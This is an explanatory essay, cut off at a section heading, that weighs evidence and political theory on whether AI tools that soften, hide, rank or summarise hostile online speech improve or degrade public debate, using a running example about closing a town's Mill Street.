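# Whether AI that softens or hides hostile speech improves or degrades online public debate

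## What AI tone filters do and what counts as hostile speech

An AI tone filter is any AI system that rewrites, hides, ranks lower or summarises messages between people so that less hostility gets through. Some are author-side tools, which act before a message is sent, usually by suggesting wording that the author can reject. Others are reader-side tools, which change or hide what a reader sees, with or without the author's knowledge. Hobbyists, start-ups and large platforms have all released these or similar tools. People disagree about whether these filters improve or damage online public debate, partly because they dispute the facts and partly because they mean different things by "hostile" and "better debate".

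### Disagreement, incivility, intolerance and threats

Take a town that plans to close its main shopping street, Mill Street, to traffic. A resident who dislikes the plan might write any of these:

- Disagreement: "I think the closure is a mistake, because the shops need deliveries."
- Incivility: "Only an idiot would close Mill Street."
- Intolerance: "With respect, residents who were born abroad should have no say in how we use Mill Street."
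- A threat: "I know where you park. Vote for this and see what happens."

Incivility is rudeness, such as insults, profanity or mockery, regardless of the point the writer is making. The communication scholar Patrícia Rossini treats it as a matter of tone. In *Beyond Incivility*, she writes that an uncivil comment contains some feature, such as a vulgar word or name-calling, that could be removed to make the comment civil without changing its substance. The "idiot" comment clearly fits this description, because without the insult it is plain opposition to the closure.

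Intolerance is speech that denies other people equal standing or rights. Rewording can't remove it because it is in the claim itself. The sentence about residents born abroad is intolerant even though it opens politely and contains no rude words. Rossini gives the example of the claim that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote.

Intolerant comments are often polite. Rossini's coders classified 12,330 comments on Brazilian political news from 2015, taken from Facebook and news sites. They marked 37.8% as uncivil and 7.8% as intolerant, and 48% of the intolerant comments were civil in tone. Only about one in nine uncivil comments was also intolerant. A filter that removed rudeness from those threads would have acted on many comments that attacked nobody's rights and missed almost half of the intolerant ones.

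The overlap between incivility and intolerance varies with the material. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) labelled 2,030 memes from a collection that AI researchers use to test hate detection. Of these, 6% were civil but intolerant, 13% were uncivil but tolerant, and 31% were both uncivil and intolerant. About one in six intolerant memes was civil, compared with nearly half of the intolerant Brazilian comments. The meme collection contains far more hateful material than an ordinary comment section, so the Brazilian figures are a better guide to everyday political talk.

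People can disagree without rudeness or intolerance, and Rossini and Maia's *Characterizing Disagreement in Online Political Talk* examines disagreement separately from both. Threats and harassment are harder to classify. Rossini counts them as intolerance, but they pose separate problems for a tone filter. A threat warns its target about what the writer may do next, so softening it hides the warning and leaves the target less safe. Harassment often consists of repeated messages, each of which can look harmless to software that reads one message at a time.

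### How software turns text into a toxicity score

A tool that hides or ranks comments needs a way to identify the hostile ones. For almost a decade, the usual choice has been Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. A website sends Perspective a comment and receives a toxicity score from 0 to 1, which estimates how likely readers are to find the comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Under Jigsaw's full definition, given in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a toxic comment is also likely to make someone leave the discussion.

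Human raters label a large number of comments, and a model then scores new text by its similarity to the ones they called toxic, according to Conversation AI, a Jigsaw research project. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, describe this labelling in Civil Comments, an archive of comments from news sites. Most comments had four raters, who saw each comment without the one it replied to and chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". Yue and Vance count a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters chose "toxic" or "very toxic". By that standard, 7.6% of 1.25 million comments were toxic.

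Perspective also gives separate scores for insults, profanity, threats and attacks on identity, so a site could treat a threat differently from a swear word. Few researchers use them that way. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service and describes a habit of keeping only the overall toxicity score. It also points out that Perspective receives a text with no information about who wrote it, to whom, or what came before. Perspective misses hatred that relies on background knowledge, and the documentation of a plugin for the forum software Discourse warns that the standard model will flag a friendly message with a swear word in it.

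A site must pick a cut-off before it can act on a score. Coral's *Toxic Comments*, a guide to comment software for news sites, gives 0.80 as the default. *Toxicity Begets Toxicity* (2025), an analysis of political podcasts, followed Perspective's guidance and flagged segments that scored above 0.70.

*Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) takes a toxicity score of 0.70 to mean that 7 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that reading because Jigsaw scaled the scores on a set of comments that was half toxic, unlike any real comment section. If a score *s* is the exact chance that a comment in that balanced set is toxic, and a share *b* of the comments on a real site is toxic, then the chance that a comment on the site with that score is toxic is *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)). With the 7.6% toxic share from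 Civil Comments, a score of 0.70 gives a chance of 16%, 0.80 gives 25% and 0.90 gives 43%.

Real scores will not fit the formula exactly, but people's reactions are consistent with it. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that only half of participants agreed with Perspective when it rated content 90% likely to be toxic. Agreement was higher for the podcasts, where the language model GPT-4o also classified 86% of the flagged segments as toxic. A cut-off that works on one kind of material can therefore flag a lot of harmless speech in another.

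Jigsaw will shut down Perspective on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and has accepted no new requests for access since February. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and the *New York Times* was among the publishers that used it. Yue and Vance expect large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to take over the labelling. These models make errors of their own, and tend to mistake the word "you" for hostility.

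### Five points at which AI can act

Suppose Tom posts in favour of closing Mill Street, and a shopkeeper replies, "Have you clowns ever run a shop? My deliveries come at ten, by van, down Mill Street. Close it all day and I'm finished. Did any of you geniuses think of that?" The comment is rude, but it also contains a fact and an argument the planners should hear. What Tom sees depends on where the AI filter is applied.

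**Suggesting wording to the author.** Before the shopkeeper posts, a tool suggests a milder version: "My deliveries come at ten, by van, down Mill Street. If it closes all day, I will lose my business. Has anyone considered that?" If the shopkeeper accepts, Tom receives the milder version and has no sign that a ruder one existed. If the shopkeeper declines, Tom receives the original, including the words "clowns" and "geniuses".

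Coral's software is an early and simpler form of this. It warns commenters whose text scores above the cut-off and gives them a chance to change it. If the revised comment still scores too high, it goes to a moderator. The software does not suggest wording, but language models can. LinkedIn, the professional network, built them into its posts and messages, though to polish the writing in general rather than to calm it. Ryan Roslansky, LinkedIn's chief executive, admitted that the feature was less popular than he had expected and said that members risked a backlash if a post looked AI-generated, Entrepreneur reported. Engadget's *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool* reports that in July 2026 LinkedIn replaced the rewriting tool with a proofreader that the company says leaves the author's voice alone. Authors who accept softer wording may therefore face a backlash if readers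 notice that AI was used.

*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "AI civility toolkit" that users would switch on themselves and that would work on both their drafts and their incoming posts. The toolkit is a design idea, not a product.

**Rewriting for the reader.** Here the shopkeeper posts the original, and a tool in Tom's browser shows him something like: "I run a shop and depend on morning deliveries by van. An all-day closure would put me out of business. Did the planners consider this?" The shopkeeper does not know that Tom sees a different version. Tom's neighbours, who lack the tool, still see the insults and may be puzzled if he replies cheerfully.

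The Firefox add-on Civilifier does this to posts on Twitter, now called X, using GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. Its page (VV, *Civilifier*) lists no users or reviews, and the add-on was last updated in July 2023. Users have to supply their own paid access to OpenAI's model, which has probably discouraged use.

**Hiding or ranking lower.** A tool classifies the comment as hostile and either removes it from Tom's feed or places it below forty others, where he is unlikely to see it. If he doesn't see it, he misses the delivery problem as well as the insult.

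One tool of this form is Bouncer, an extension that filters X. Its Chrome version has 10,000 users, according to its store page (Imbue's *Bouncer*, last updated in November 2026). Users type in what they want removed, which can be a topic or a tone, such as "arrogance" or "pessimism". Bouncer lists every post it has removed, with a reason for each, so Tom could find the shopkeeper's comment and restore it. Imbue also says that X's own algorithm detects over a day or two which posts the user no longer looks at and adjusts the feed to match, so hiding posts can affect what X shows later.

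Ranking is gentler, and Tom would probably never know it had happened. The Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility* describes moving civil posts up a feed, which pushes rude ones down. Researchers led by Jonathan Stray tried this with Perspective scores on Facebook, Reddit and X during the 2024 US election season. In other cases, the owner of the space decides. *YouTube adds AI-powered comment filtering* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that YouTube added AI tools in June 2026 that group similar comments so that channel managers can review, answer or delete them together. Deleting a comment removes it for every viewer, whereas Bouncer hides it from only one.

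If the AI **summarises the thread**, Tom reads a report instead of the comments: "Opponents argue that an all-day closure would block deliveries and could close some shops. Supporters expect more visitors on foot." He learns the opponents' argument, but not that a shopkeeper made it, how many people raised it, or how angry they were.

The journalist Gina Chua built a tool of this kind, The Politer, in August 2026, during a lunch break at a coding workshop, by chatting with Anthropic's model Claude for about an hour. Chua explains in *Politeness Man* (2026) that it discards the insults in a thread, looks for the underlying arguments, and puts the best version of each into a neutral report. Chua tried it on a quarrel about transgender players in the WNBA, the US women's basketball league, and it reduced 500 comments to 500 words. Chua thought some of the arguments were poor but found the report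 useful because it showed what each side was claiming. The Politer is a demonstration with no user base. Because it also strengthens the arguments instead of only removing insults, a reader may come away with a stronger case than anyone in the thread had made.

**Writing the reply.** Tom sees the original message, and AI writes his answer: "Thank you for raising deliveries. Would a closure that starts at eleven work for you?" Now the shopkeeper is the one who receives a polite message written by AI, and he or she cannot know whether Tom cares about the delivery vans or just sent what the AI wrote. This is not strictly filtering, since the original message arrives unchanged, but it has the same aim of keeping hostility out of the exchange.

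Nobody has published a count of people who use AI to answer hostile comments. Machine-written replies in general are common. LinkedIn's product chief says the company blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comments every day (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*). Most of these are presumably meant more to promote the poster than to calm an argument.

Other tools mediate between people who disagree without altering their messages. Sway pairs students with opposing opinions for private text conversations, in which an AI facilitator helps them examine their reasoning. *The Disagreement Lab* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Sway has hosted almost 14,000 conversations and has users at more than 100 institutions. It also mentions a 2025 survey of more than 70 emerging tools for public discourse. The same organisation asks where AI might smooth over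 real differences and create "artificial agreement". This concern applies more strongly to tools that change the words.

### What "better debate" can mean

Whether any of these tools helps Tom and the shopkeeper depends on what one wants from their exchange. People who study or build such tools have at least six different things in mind:

- Participants feel respected, and feel that the other side has understood them.
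- More people take part, including those whom hostility would drive away.
- Arguments get a hearing, so that the planners learn about the ten o'clock van.
- Readers judge other people accurately, including how many object and how strongly.
- Opponents dislike each other less. Researchers often measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. A related goal is democratic reciprocity, the willingness to grant opponents the same right to hold and argue their views that one wants for oneself.
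- Nobody steers opinions. A filter should leave alone the stance of a message, meaning the side it takes and how strongly.

These goals can conflict. Hiding the shopkeeper's comment may spare Tom an insult and keep him in the discussion, but it also hides the argument about deliveries. A polite rewrite shows him the argument but may lead him to believe wrongly that his opponents are calm.

One view is that hostility drives people out of debate and stops the rest from listening, so softening it improves debate. Another is that blunt speech conveys information and helps people who would otherwise be ignored get heard, so softening it degrades debate. A third is that the effect depends on who controls the filter, because a reader who chooses a filter, can see what it removed and can switch it off is in a different position from a reader whose platform filters speech without telling anyone.

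## The view that hostility damages debate and softening it helps

People who want AI to soften hostile speech usually start from an idea about what public debate is for. Theorists of deliberative democracy hold that a law is legitimate partly because the people who must obey it had a chance to hear the reasons for it, dispute them and offer their own. On this theory, an insult not only hurts someone's feelings but also interferes with the debate that helps make the law legitimate.

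### What citizens owe one another

The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson call the central duty reciprocity. Citizens who want to impose a rule on others should defend it with reasons those others could accept, even if they remain unpersuaded. "Close Mill Street because the fumes harm children" meets this standard, since a shopkeeper can weigh the harm against the need for deliveries, but "Close Mill Street because my faith demands it" does not, since most residents don't share the faith. When people still disagree, Gutmann and Thompson ask them to treat each other's positions as morally serious and to look for the justification that rejects as little of the opposing view as possible. Their standard is more demanding than the democratic reciprocity measured in surveys.

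The philosopher Jürgen Habermas reaches a similar conclusion from the way language works. Someone who makes a serious claim implicitly offers to defend it if a listener objects, and the listener is free to reject it. Habermas contrasts this with speech that uses pressure or manipulation to get a result. He holds that a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a discussion decided only by the better argument. Such discussion takes place in what he calls the "public sphere", which Cheng and colleagues, who designed the AI civility toolkit, describe as a space where citizens deliberate on common concerns outside direct state or market control.

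An insult works against all this. "Only an idiot would close Mill Street" gives Tom, who supports the closure, no reason to consider. It moves the subject from the street to his intelligence, and he can hardly change his mind about the street without seeming to admit he was an idiot. It also suggests that the writer doesn't expect to learn anything from his answer.

In this theory, though, giving reasons matters more than good manners. The shopkeeper who called the supporters "clowns" also gave a reason, that deliveries come at ten, and so contributed more than a courteous opponent who refuses to explain anything. People who hold this view want to keep the shopkeeper's reason and drop the insult.

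Whether softening or hiding hostile speech would improve real debates depends on how hostility affects people. Critics of hostility claim that it drives participants out, distorts readers' judgment and spreads from one commenter to the next, and that it comes mostly from a small, loud minority. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### Whether hostility drives people out

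Surveys link hostility to lower political participation, but they show only a correlation. *Low Government Performance and Uncivil Political Posts on Social Media* (2021) cites a finding by Yamamoto and colleagues that people who often encounter online incivility participate less in politics, online and offline. *How do healthy political discussions invigorate online participation* uses a survey of more than 28,000 people in 17 European countries, which asked whether political talk seemed more polite online than offline. The belief that online talk was more polite predicted online participation most strongly among people tired of political discussion, and less among those who found it fun. If the link is causal, softening hostile posts would most help the people who are tired of political discussion. But people who participate often may also get used to the tone and stop noticing it.

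Experiments can rule out that explanation. *Negative Impact of Online Political Incivility on Willingness to See Political Comments* (2024) reports one from Japan in which incivility made people less willing to see political comments. The researchers told participants beforehand that they would see a comment criticising people who held a certain opinion, and only those who consented could continue. The people most averse to such comments probably left at that point, so the experiment may understate the effect.

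People who don't want to read hostile comments don't necessarily withdraw from politics, and experiments on withdrawal have mostly found no effect. *The Effects of Political Incivility on Political Trust and Political Participation* (Van't Riet and Van Stekelenburg, 2022) pooled experiments from 24 manuscripts containing 35 studies. The average effect on participation was a Hedges' *g* of −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.08), where *g* is the difference between people who encountered incivility and people who didn't, in standard deviations. That is hard to distinguish from no effect, although the effect was more negative in European studies than in American ones.

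The pooled studies were small, and most tested fairly mild rudeness. Pedersen, Thau and Petersen (2025), in *Exposure to Online Abuse of Politicians Does Not Scare Citizens Away*, therefore tested harsher messages on 2,000 Danes. One group saw no messages, another saw mildly critical messages that people had sent to politicians, and a third saw real abuse, including sexist remarks and threats of violence. Participants rated the critical messages 7.9 out of 10 for acceptability and the abuse 0.7, so they clearly noticed the difference. They then answered 12 questions about their plans, such as whether they would vote, join discussions or run for office.

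Abuse didn't lower those intentions, either overall or among women or people who dislike conflict. Some exploratory models showed a small increase. The experiment was large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. But it measured intentions right after a brief exposure, and participants saw abuse of politicians rather than of people like themselves. In surveys that Pedersen and colleagues review, politicians who receive such abuse report speaking up less, and some say they are less willing to run again. Hostility may therefore make its targets speak less even if it doesn't deter people who see it.

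*Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024) also did not find that people leave conversations on real platforms in response to hostility. The study analysed about 500 million comments from eight platforms over 34 years, from the early discussion network Usenet to Twitter and YouTube, and counted a comment as toxic if its Perspective score was above 0.6. The researchers cut long threads into equal slices and calculated the ratio of different users to comments in each slice. This ratio fell as threads went on, so fewer people were writing more of the comments. But the share of toxic comments stayed about the same throughout, and participation fell in much the same way in toxic and non-toxic threads.

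This undercuts part of Perspective's definition of a toxic comment as one likely to make someone leave the discussion. Hostile conversations on Twitter ran longer than others, according to *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets* (2022). Neither analysis can detect the people who matter most to the claim, those who read a thread and decided never to comment, and Avalle and colleagues acknowledge this. Khan's *Does the Internet Make Us Hostile?* summarises surveys and experiments that Alexander Bor and Michael Bang Petersen ran in Denmark and the United States on who joins political arguments. In two of their three samples, people who were not hostile themselves tended to avoid political discussion online, even when it was civil.

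Hostility can also lead a site to close a debate. Many news sites have shut their comment sections because moderation costs too much, and others open comments on only some articles. *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation* (Rajadesingan, 2026) compares the *New York Times* before and after it began using AI to predict which comments its moderators would reject. The newspaper opened more articles to comments, prolific commenters wrote more, and moderately active commenters became a larger share of the total. The quality of published comments, measured in eight ways, barely changed. The growth was largest in soft news such as lifestyle coverage and smaller for contentious social issues, where hostility is the biggest worry. Other changes at the newspaper may explain part of the growth.

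### Whether rude comments distort judgment

The best-known evidence that hostility harms readers who never comment is the "nasty effect". For *The "Nasty Effect"* (2014), Anderson, Brossard and colleagues gave a representative sample of Americans a blog post about nanotechnology, which most of them knew little about. In *Nasty Effect*, a WFDD radio interview, Dominique Brossard says that more than 1,000 people took part and that a science writer helped the team write the post as a balanced story on the risks and benefits of nanosilver. Some participants saw civil comments below the story, and others saw rude ones, which Brossard called "quite tame".

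Readers who saw the rude comments became more divided over how risky the technology was, depending on how religious they were and how much they already supported it. Anderson and colleagues suggest that people who find a discussion hostile fall back on their existing values instead of the information in front of them. The study found that rude comments polarized readers, not that they turned readers against a story's subject, as it is often taken to show. For deliberative theorists, polarization may be worse, since readers of the same balanced article came away disagreeing more.

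Later researchers also studied how incivility affects readers' views of news outlets and other people. According to *Toxic Talk*, incivility can make readers think society is more polarized. Rajadesingan cites research suggesting that rude comments can make readers think less of the journalism above them. In Van't Riet and Van Stekelenburg's analysis, incivility also lowered political trust (*g* = −0.19), so the average person who encountered it trusted politics less than about 58% of those who hadn't. The effect was larger for video than for other media and in the United States than in Europe. There were signs that journals had published positive results more readily than null ones.

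Comments also influence readers without being rude. Chen pooled studies that compared positive comments with negative ones and found that positive comments led readers to rate the original message more favourably (a correlation of 0.22) and to hold beliefs closer to those in the comments (0.29). So a courteous comment that criticises an article can still lower a reader's opinion of it. Softening would remove only the part of the influence that comes from rudeness. Its supporters want this because they think people should influence each other by giving reasons.

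### Whether hostility spreads

If rude comments lead to more rude comments, softening one early could keep the whole thread civil. *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets* offers some support. It found that a toxic first direct reply to the first toxic tweet led to a more toxic conversation, and it suggests that calm replies might counteract this. Rudeness may also spread from one subject to another, as *Incivility in Public Health Policy Discussions Spills Over to Public Engagement* (2025) reports for debates about health and climate.

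These patterns are observational, so a touchy subject could cause both the rude first reply and the rude ones after it. People may also learn over months or years what a site tolerates. Blumer and Kleinberg (2024), in *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*, followed users across nearly 500 million comments on Reddit and Wikipedia over 14 years. Before 2013, users on both sites tended to become less toxic the longer they stayed, but after 2013 they tended to become more toxic. This fits the idea that newcomers copy the people around them, but changes in who joined and who stayed could also explain it.

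Some evidence suggests that hostile posts do not simply set off more hostility. Avalle and colleagues found that toxicity did not usually build up as a thread went on. Toxic comments didn't earn more likes either, so approval from other users probably doesn't drive them. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, tested the idea directly by hiding offensive posts on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor. They found that people did not write fewer of their own, even when they removed almost all views of offensive posts. Hostility probably spreads more through direct replies than through posts people scroll past, and the case for softening is strongest for replies.

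### Whether a small minority is responsible

Bor and Petersen (2021), in *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, found that hostile people were about equally hostile online and face to face. Their eight studies, with 8,434 participants, tested the common explanation that the internet makes people more hostile. Hostile people tended to be driven by a desire for status and drawn to politics, and online discussion felt worse partly because more strangers could see their behavior. Petersen and Bor (2022), in *Hostility in political debates online and offline*, add that young men are both the main offenders and the main targets. This complicates the claim that hostility mainly pushes women out, although women may dislike it more.

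*Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing that hostile people write most of the comments, which Bor and Petersen don't show. In the Reddit data it uses, 3.1% of active accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment in 18 months, and those accounts wrote 33% of everything on the site, both toxic and harmless. In the first of three surveys, Americans guessed 38% for both figures, so they were nearly right about how much these accounts wrote but overestimated how many there were by a factor of 12.

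The error affected how they saw their country. In a follow-up experiment with 611 people, those who learned the real figures felt better and thought the nation was in less moral decline than those who read about Reddit's history, but they were no less cynical about people in general and no more trusting.

The evidence supports the view that a small minority is responsible for severe abuse, but not for ordinary rudeness, which many people commit now and then. The 3.1% figure uses a severe toxicity score of 0.90, and when Lee and colleagues lowered the cut-off to 0.50, the share of accounts rose to 33.1%. Avalle and colleagues found that only between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 users were extremely toxic, but that most active users had written at least one toxic comment. Their cut-off probably flags many comments that most readers would tolerate. Blumer and Kleinberg found that the most toxic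 users were the most active ones on Reddit but the least active ones on Wikipedia.

Author-side tools suit occasional offenders, because someone who snaps after a bad day may welcome a milder draft. People who insult opponents to gain status have little reason to accept one, so only reader-side tools or moderators can do much about them.

### Why reword instead of remove

Deleting a rude comment also deletes any argument in it, and for anyone who values deliberation, that loss outweighs the benefit. Rewording the comment keeps both the argument and the person who made it in the discussion. Rewording works for incivility but not for intolerant claims or threats.

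The fullest recent defence of this approach comes from Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*. They start from the success of organised deliberation, in which participants learn about an issue, moderate their views and dislike their opponents less. Such events are expensive because they need facilitators, careful sampling and often a venue. Citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members. Anyone can join an online forum, but few exchanges there go well. They think AI could close this gap by doing work that now needs trained staff, such as prompting people to reflect before they post, summarising thousands of contributions and checking for civility.

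Enríquez and colleagues identify four kinds of obstacles to good discussion: people have limited attention, they distrust the other side, platforms let a few voices dominate, and the companies that run them earn money from outrage. Distrust reinforces itself, since people who overestimate how extreme their opponents are may become hostile first. Civility tools mainly address this distrust. Enríquez and colleagues want such tools to flag offensive language and suggest other wording, while leaving real disagreement alone. They cite an experiment by Argyle and colleagues in which AI-suggested rewording improved democratic reciprocity without changing anyone's views on policy.

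Their main condition is that AI must not do people's reasoning for them. Deliberation changes people because they have to justify themselves and listen, so AI that produced agreement without that effort would defeat the purpose. They therefore separate AI that helps people meet norms they already accept from AI that enforces norms on them. Help should be optional and offer several wordings instead of one, and a person should approve anything the AI writes. Tom's browser, which rewrites the shopkeeper's comment without the shopkeeper's knowledge, fits these conditions much less well than a suggestion the shopkeeper can refuse.

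Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence shows these tools can work in carefully designed settings, but not that they work reliably elsewhere. They also require that the tools only help people live up to their own norms. Such tools will not change how deliberately hostile people write, because those people don't accept the norm of civility.

### Whether hostility is a cause or a symptom

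One objection is that people are rude because they disagree about something important or because their society is in trouble, so softening their words would leave the cause in place. Some of the best support for this comes from Avalle and colleagues. In four of their datasets, they estimated users' politics from the news outlets they liked, then measured how widely opinions were spread within each thread. Longer threads had both a wider spread of opinion and more toxicity. They suggest that polarization may shape discussions more than toxicity does.

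Online hostility also depends on conditions that a tone filter can't change, such as economic inequality and how democratic a country is. Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries for *Social media users experience more political hostility*. They found that people in less democratic and less economically equal countries encountered more hostility online. In every country, people who were hostile online were also hostile offline and cared more about status. The researchers argue that inequality makes people compete harder for status.

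Both accounts predict that hostility and bad debate will occur together, so correlations can't separate them. An experiment can do so by varying the tone of comments independently of whether they disagree with the reader. *Incivility makes me angrier than uncivil disagreement* (Rosenberg, 2025) did this with news comments in a population survey. Rude comments raised readers' anger and anxiety even without disagreement, and readers were angrier at rudeness alone than at rudeness combined with disagreement. If rudeness were only a by-product of disagreement, it should have had little effect on its own.

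Together with the nasty effect and the small loss of political trust, this is good evidence that rudeness does some harm by itself. Experiments give much less support to the claim that rudeness drives bystanders out of politics, and the Nextdoor trials suggest that hiding it doesn't make people write more politely. Softening a comment may make its reader less angry and a fair hearing more likely, but the dispute behind it continues.

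## The view that blunt disagreement has value

Some people think public debate needs more open conflict. They fear that a filter meant to remove hostility will also remove disagreement, or something in angry speech that listeners ought to hear. Philosophers, political theorists and activists have made four main arguments: that beliefs need to be challenged, that politics is a contest, that anger can be the right response to a wrong, and that powerful people use demands for civility to silence others. How much these count against AI tone filters depends on whether the arguments defend contradicting people or insulting them.

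### Being contradicted and being insulted

The shopkeeper's comment about Mill Street contradicted Tom with the fact about the ten o'clock van and insulted him with the word "clowns." Contradiction concerns content and insult concerns tone, and either can occur without the other. Someone can tell Tom "Your plan would bankrupt me" without insulting him, and a fellow supporter can call him a clown for missing a meeting.

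An ideal tone filter would remove only the harsh tone of a message and keep all of the disagreement. Real filters fall short of this, but the ideal is a useful test because an argument that still holds against it is an objection to softening itself, not just to bad software.

Some experiments separate disagreement from tone. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, participants faced counterarguments that differed in whether they were respectful, relied on evidence or emotion, signalled a willingness to compromise, or named a party. Respectful counterarguments raised the chance of a high-quality reply by nine percentage points, evidence raised it by six and willingness to compromise by five. But a reply counted as high-quality only if it was respectful, so part of the nine-point gain may come from people matching the tone they received.

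Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested disagreement without insults in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. They asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue, write down their position and discuss it with a chatbot for up to four exchanges. The chatbot represented either the participant's party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. The researchers instructed it to stay respectful in every condition.

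The table compares each arm with the one in which a chatbot from the participant's own party agreed with them. Affective polarization, calculated from 0-to-100 warmth ratings, averaged 47.5 points beforehand. Participants rated their satisfaction and their willingness to have more such discussions on five-point scales.

| Chatbot | Participants | Affective polarization | Satisfaction | Willingness |
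|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, agrees | 488 | baseline | baseline | baseline |
| Own party, disagrees | 501 | −3.12 | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| Other party, agrees | 496 | −5.29 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Other party, disagrees | 497 | −3.02 | −0.71 | −0.82 |

Polarization fell most when an opponent agreed with the participant, so the largest effect did not come from disagreement. Kim and colleagues conclude that the surprise matters because it weakens the link people assume between a party and a position. Disagreement from the participant's own party also reduced polarization, but mainly by making participants feel less warmly towards that party, rather than more warmly towards the other. The drop in the last row disappeared when the researchers counted only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance. Participants' own positions did not shift, and nearly all the effects had disappeared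 among the 1,627 who returned at least four weeks later.

The experiment provides more evidence about contradiction in what people wrote. Those who faced a disagreeing opponent wrote the fullest and most relevant replies, about half a standard deviation above the baseline on each measure, and were not measurably more toxic. They were also the least willing to have such a discussion again. Polite contradiction can therefore make people argue better but enjoy it less, so they may not seek it out. However, the researchers told only the disagreeing chatbots to correct false beliefs about how far apart the parties are, which may explain some of the effects.

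### Whether rudeness gets attention

A practical defence of rudeness is that it makes people notice politics and take part. The political scientists Deborah Brooks and John Geer found that Americans judged uncivil campaign messages less fair and less informative than civil ones, but that the messages, if anything, slightly raised political engagement. Diana Mutz, another political scientist, staged television debates in which actors playing candidates made the same arguments politely or rudely. Rudeness held viewers' attention, but combined with close-up shots of the speakers, it made them see the side they opposed as less legitimate.

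Online evidence is also mixed. The analysis of toxic tweets found that hostile Twitter conversations run longer than others, but pooled experiments show almost no average effect of incivility on participation. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* notes that the emotional arousal that often accompanies incivility can go with more engagement. That paper also found that replying to hateful posts with insults, anger or attempts to make the other group look weak was mostly followed by worse discussion, while simply stating an opinion was followed by better discussion.

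Rudeness can win attention for a message while harming the conversation around it. This advantage in attention shrinks when everyone is rude, and a filter that softened all comments equally would remove it. The loss would matter most to people who have no other way to get noticed.

### Beliefs need opponents

The British philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic argument for open contradiction in the second chapter of *On Liberty*. Mill (1859), in *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, gives four reasons against silencing an opinion:

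- It may be true.
- If it is mostly false, it may still contain part of the truth that the accepted opinion lacks.
- If the accepted opinion is completely true but nobody contests it, people will hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it.
- Eventually they will forget what it means, and it will stop affecting how they live.

Mill wants people to hear opposing arguments in their strongest form from people who believe them. Where a truth has no opponents left, he thinks teachers should invent them, as medieval universities did in their formal disputations. He admits that free discussion often makes partisans more extreme, and says the benefit goes to "the calmer and more disinterested bystander". In the Mill Street dispute, that bystander would be a resident who has no firm opinion and reads both Tom and the shopkeeper.

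The "nasty effect" is a problem for this view, because rude comments that divide readers may turn Mill's calm bystander into another partisan. Mill himself says each side needs to be "so advocated as to be listened to". A reader who stops reading at the word "clowns" never learns about the van, so their belief goes untested.

At the end of the second chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill considers the proposal that people may express any opinion as long as they do so temperately. He doubts that anyone can say where temperate discussion ends. If the test is whether the opponent takes offence, he argues, every powerful attack fails it, because people tend to see anyone whose argument they struggle to answer as intemperate. The same problem applies to toxicity scores, because raters who dislike a conclusion may hear rudeness in it.

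Mill also thinks that suppressing facts, misstating the case and misrepresenting an opponent's opinion are worse than rudeness, but that people so often do these things in good faith that nobody can fairly punish them. *Norm violations in online discourse* finds a similar pattern among users of a discussion platform, who mostly agreed on which uncivil comments moderators should remove but disagreed widely about comments that broke norms of knowledge and reasoning. A tone filter targets the offences that people agree on more easily, but it can let a misleading argument through unchanged.

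Mill's concern about insults is fairness. Critics of invective would deserve more sympathy, he writes, if they wanted to forbid it to both sides, but usually they object only when someone uses it against the prevailing opinion. He thinks abuse from the prevailing side does more harm, because it deters people from holding unpopular opinions and from listening to those who do. People with unpopular opinions already have to speak carefully to get a hearing. If he had to choose, Mill would restrain the majority's abuse. But he wants law and authority to restrain neither side, and leaves public opinion to judge each case.

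An ideal filter would leave every contradiction in place, so Mill's main argument is not an objection to it. If it softened both sides equally, it would even remove hostile language, which he thinks mostly helps the majority. His doubt about where to draw the line is still an objection to real filters.

Mill's wish that people hear arguments from those who believe them also counts against AI summaries, which replace the believer's account with a machine's. Exchanges between real people fit his view better. The founder of Sway, a student discussion service, says close to half of participants are surprised by how good the other side's reasons are, according to Tech and Social Cohesion. The organisation also describes Discuto, a tool that lets people argue the other side or practise against an AI before they enter a public discussion. Mill would probably have classed Discuto with the invented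 opponents he recommends when real ones are missing.

### Politics as a contest

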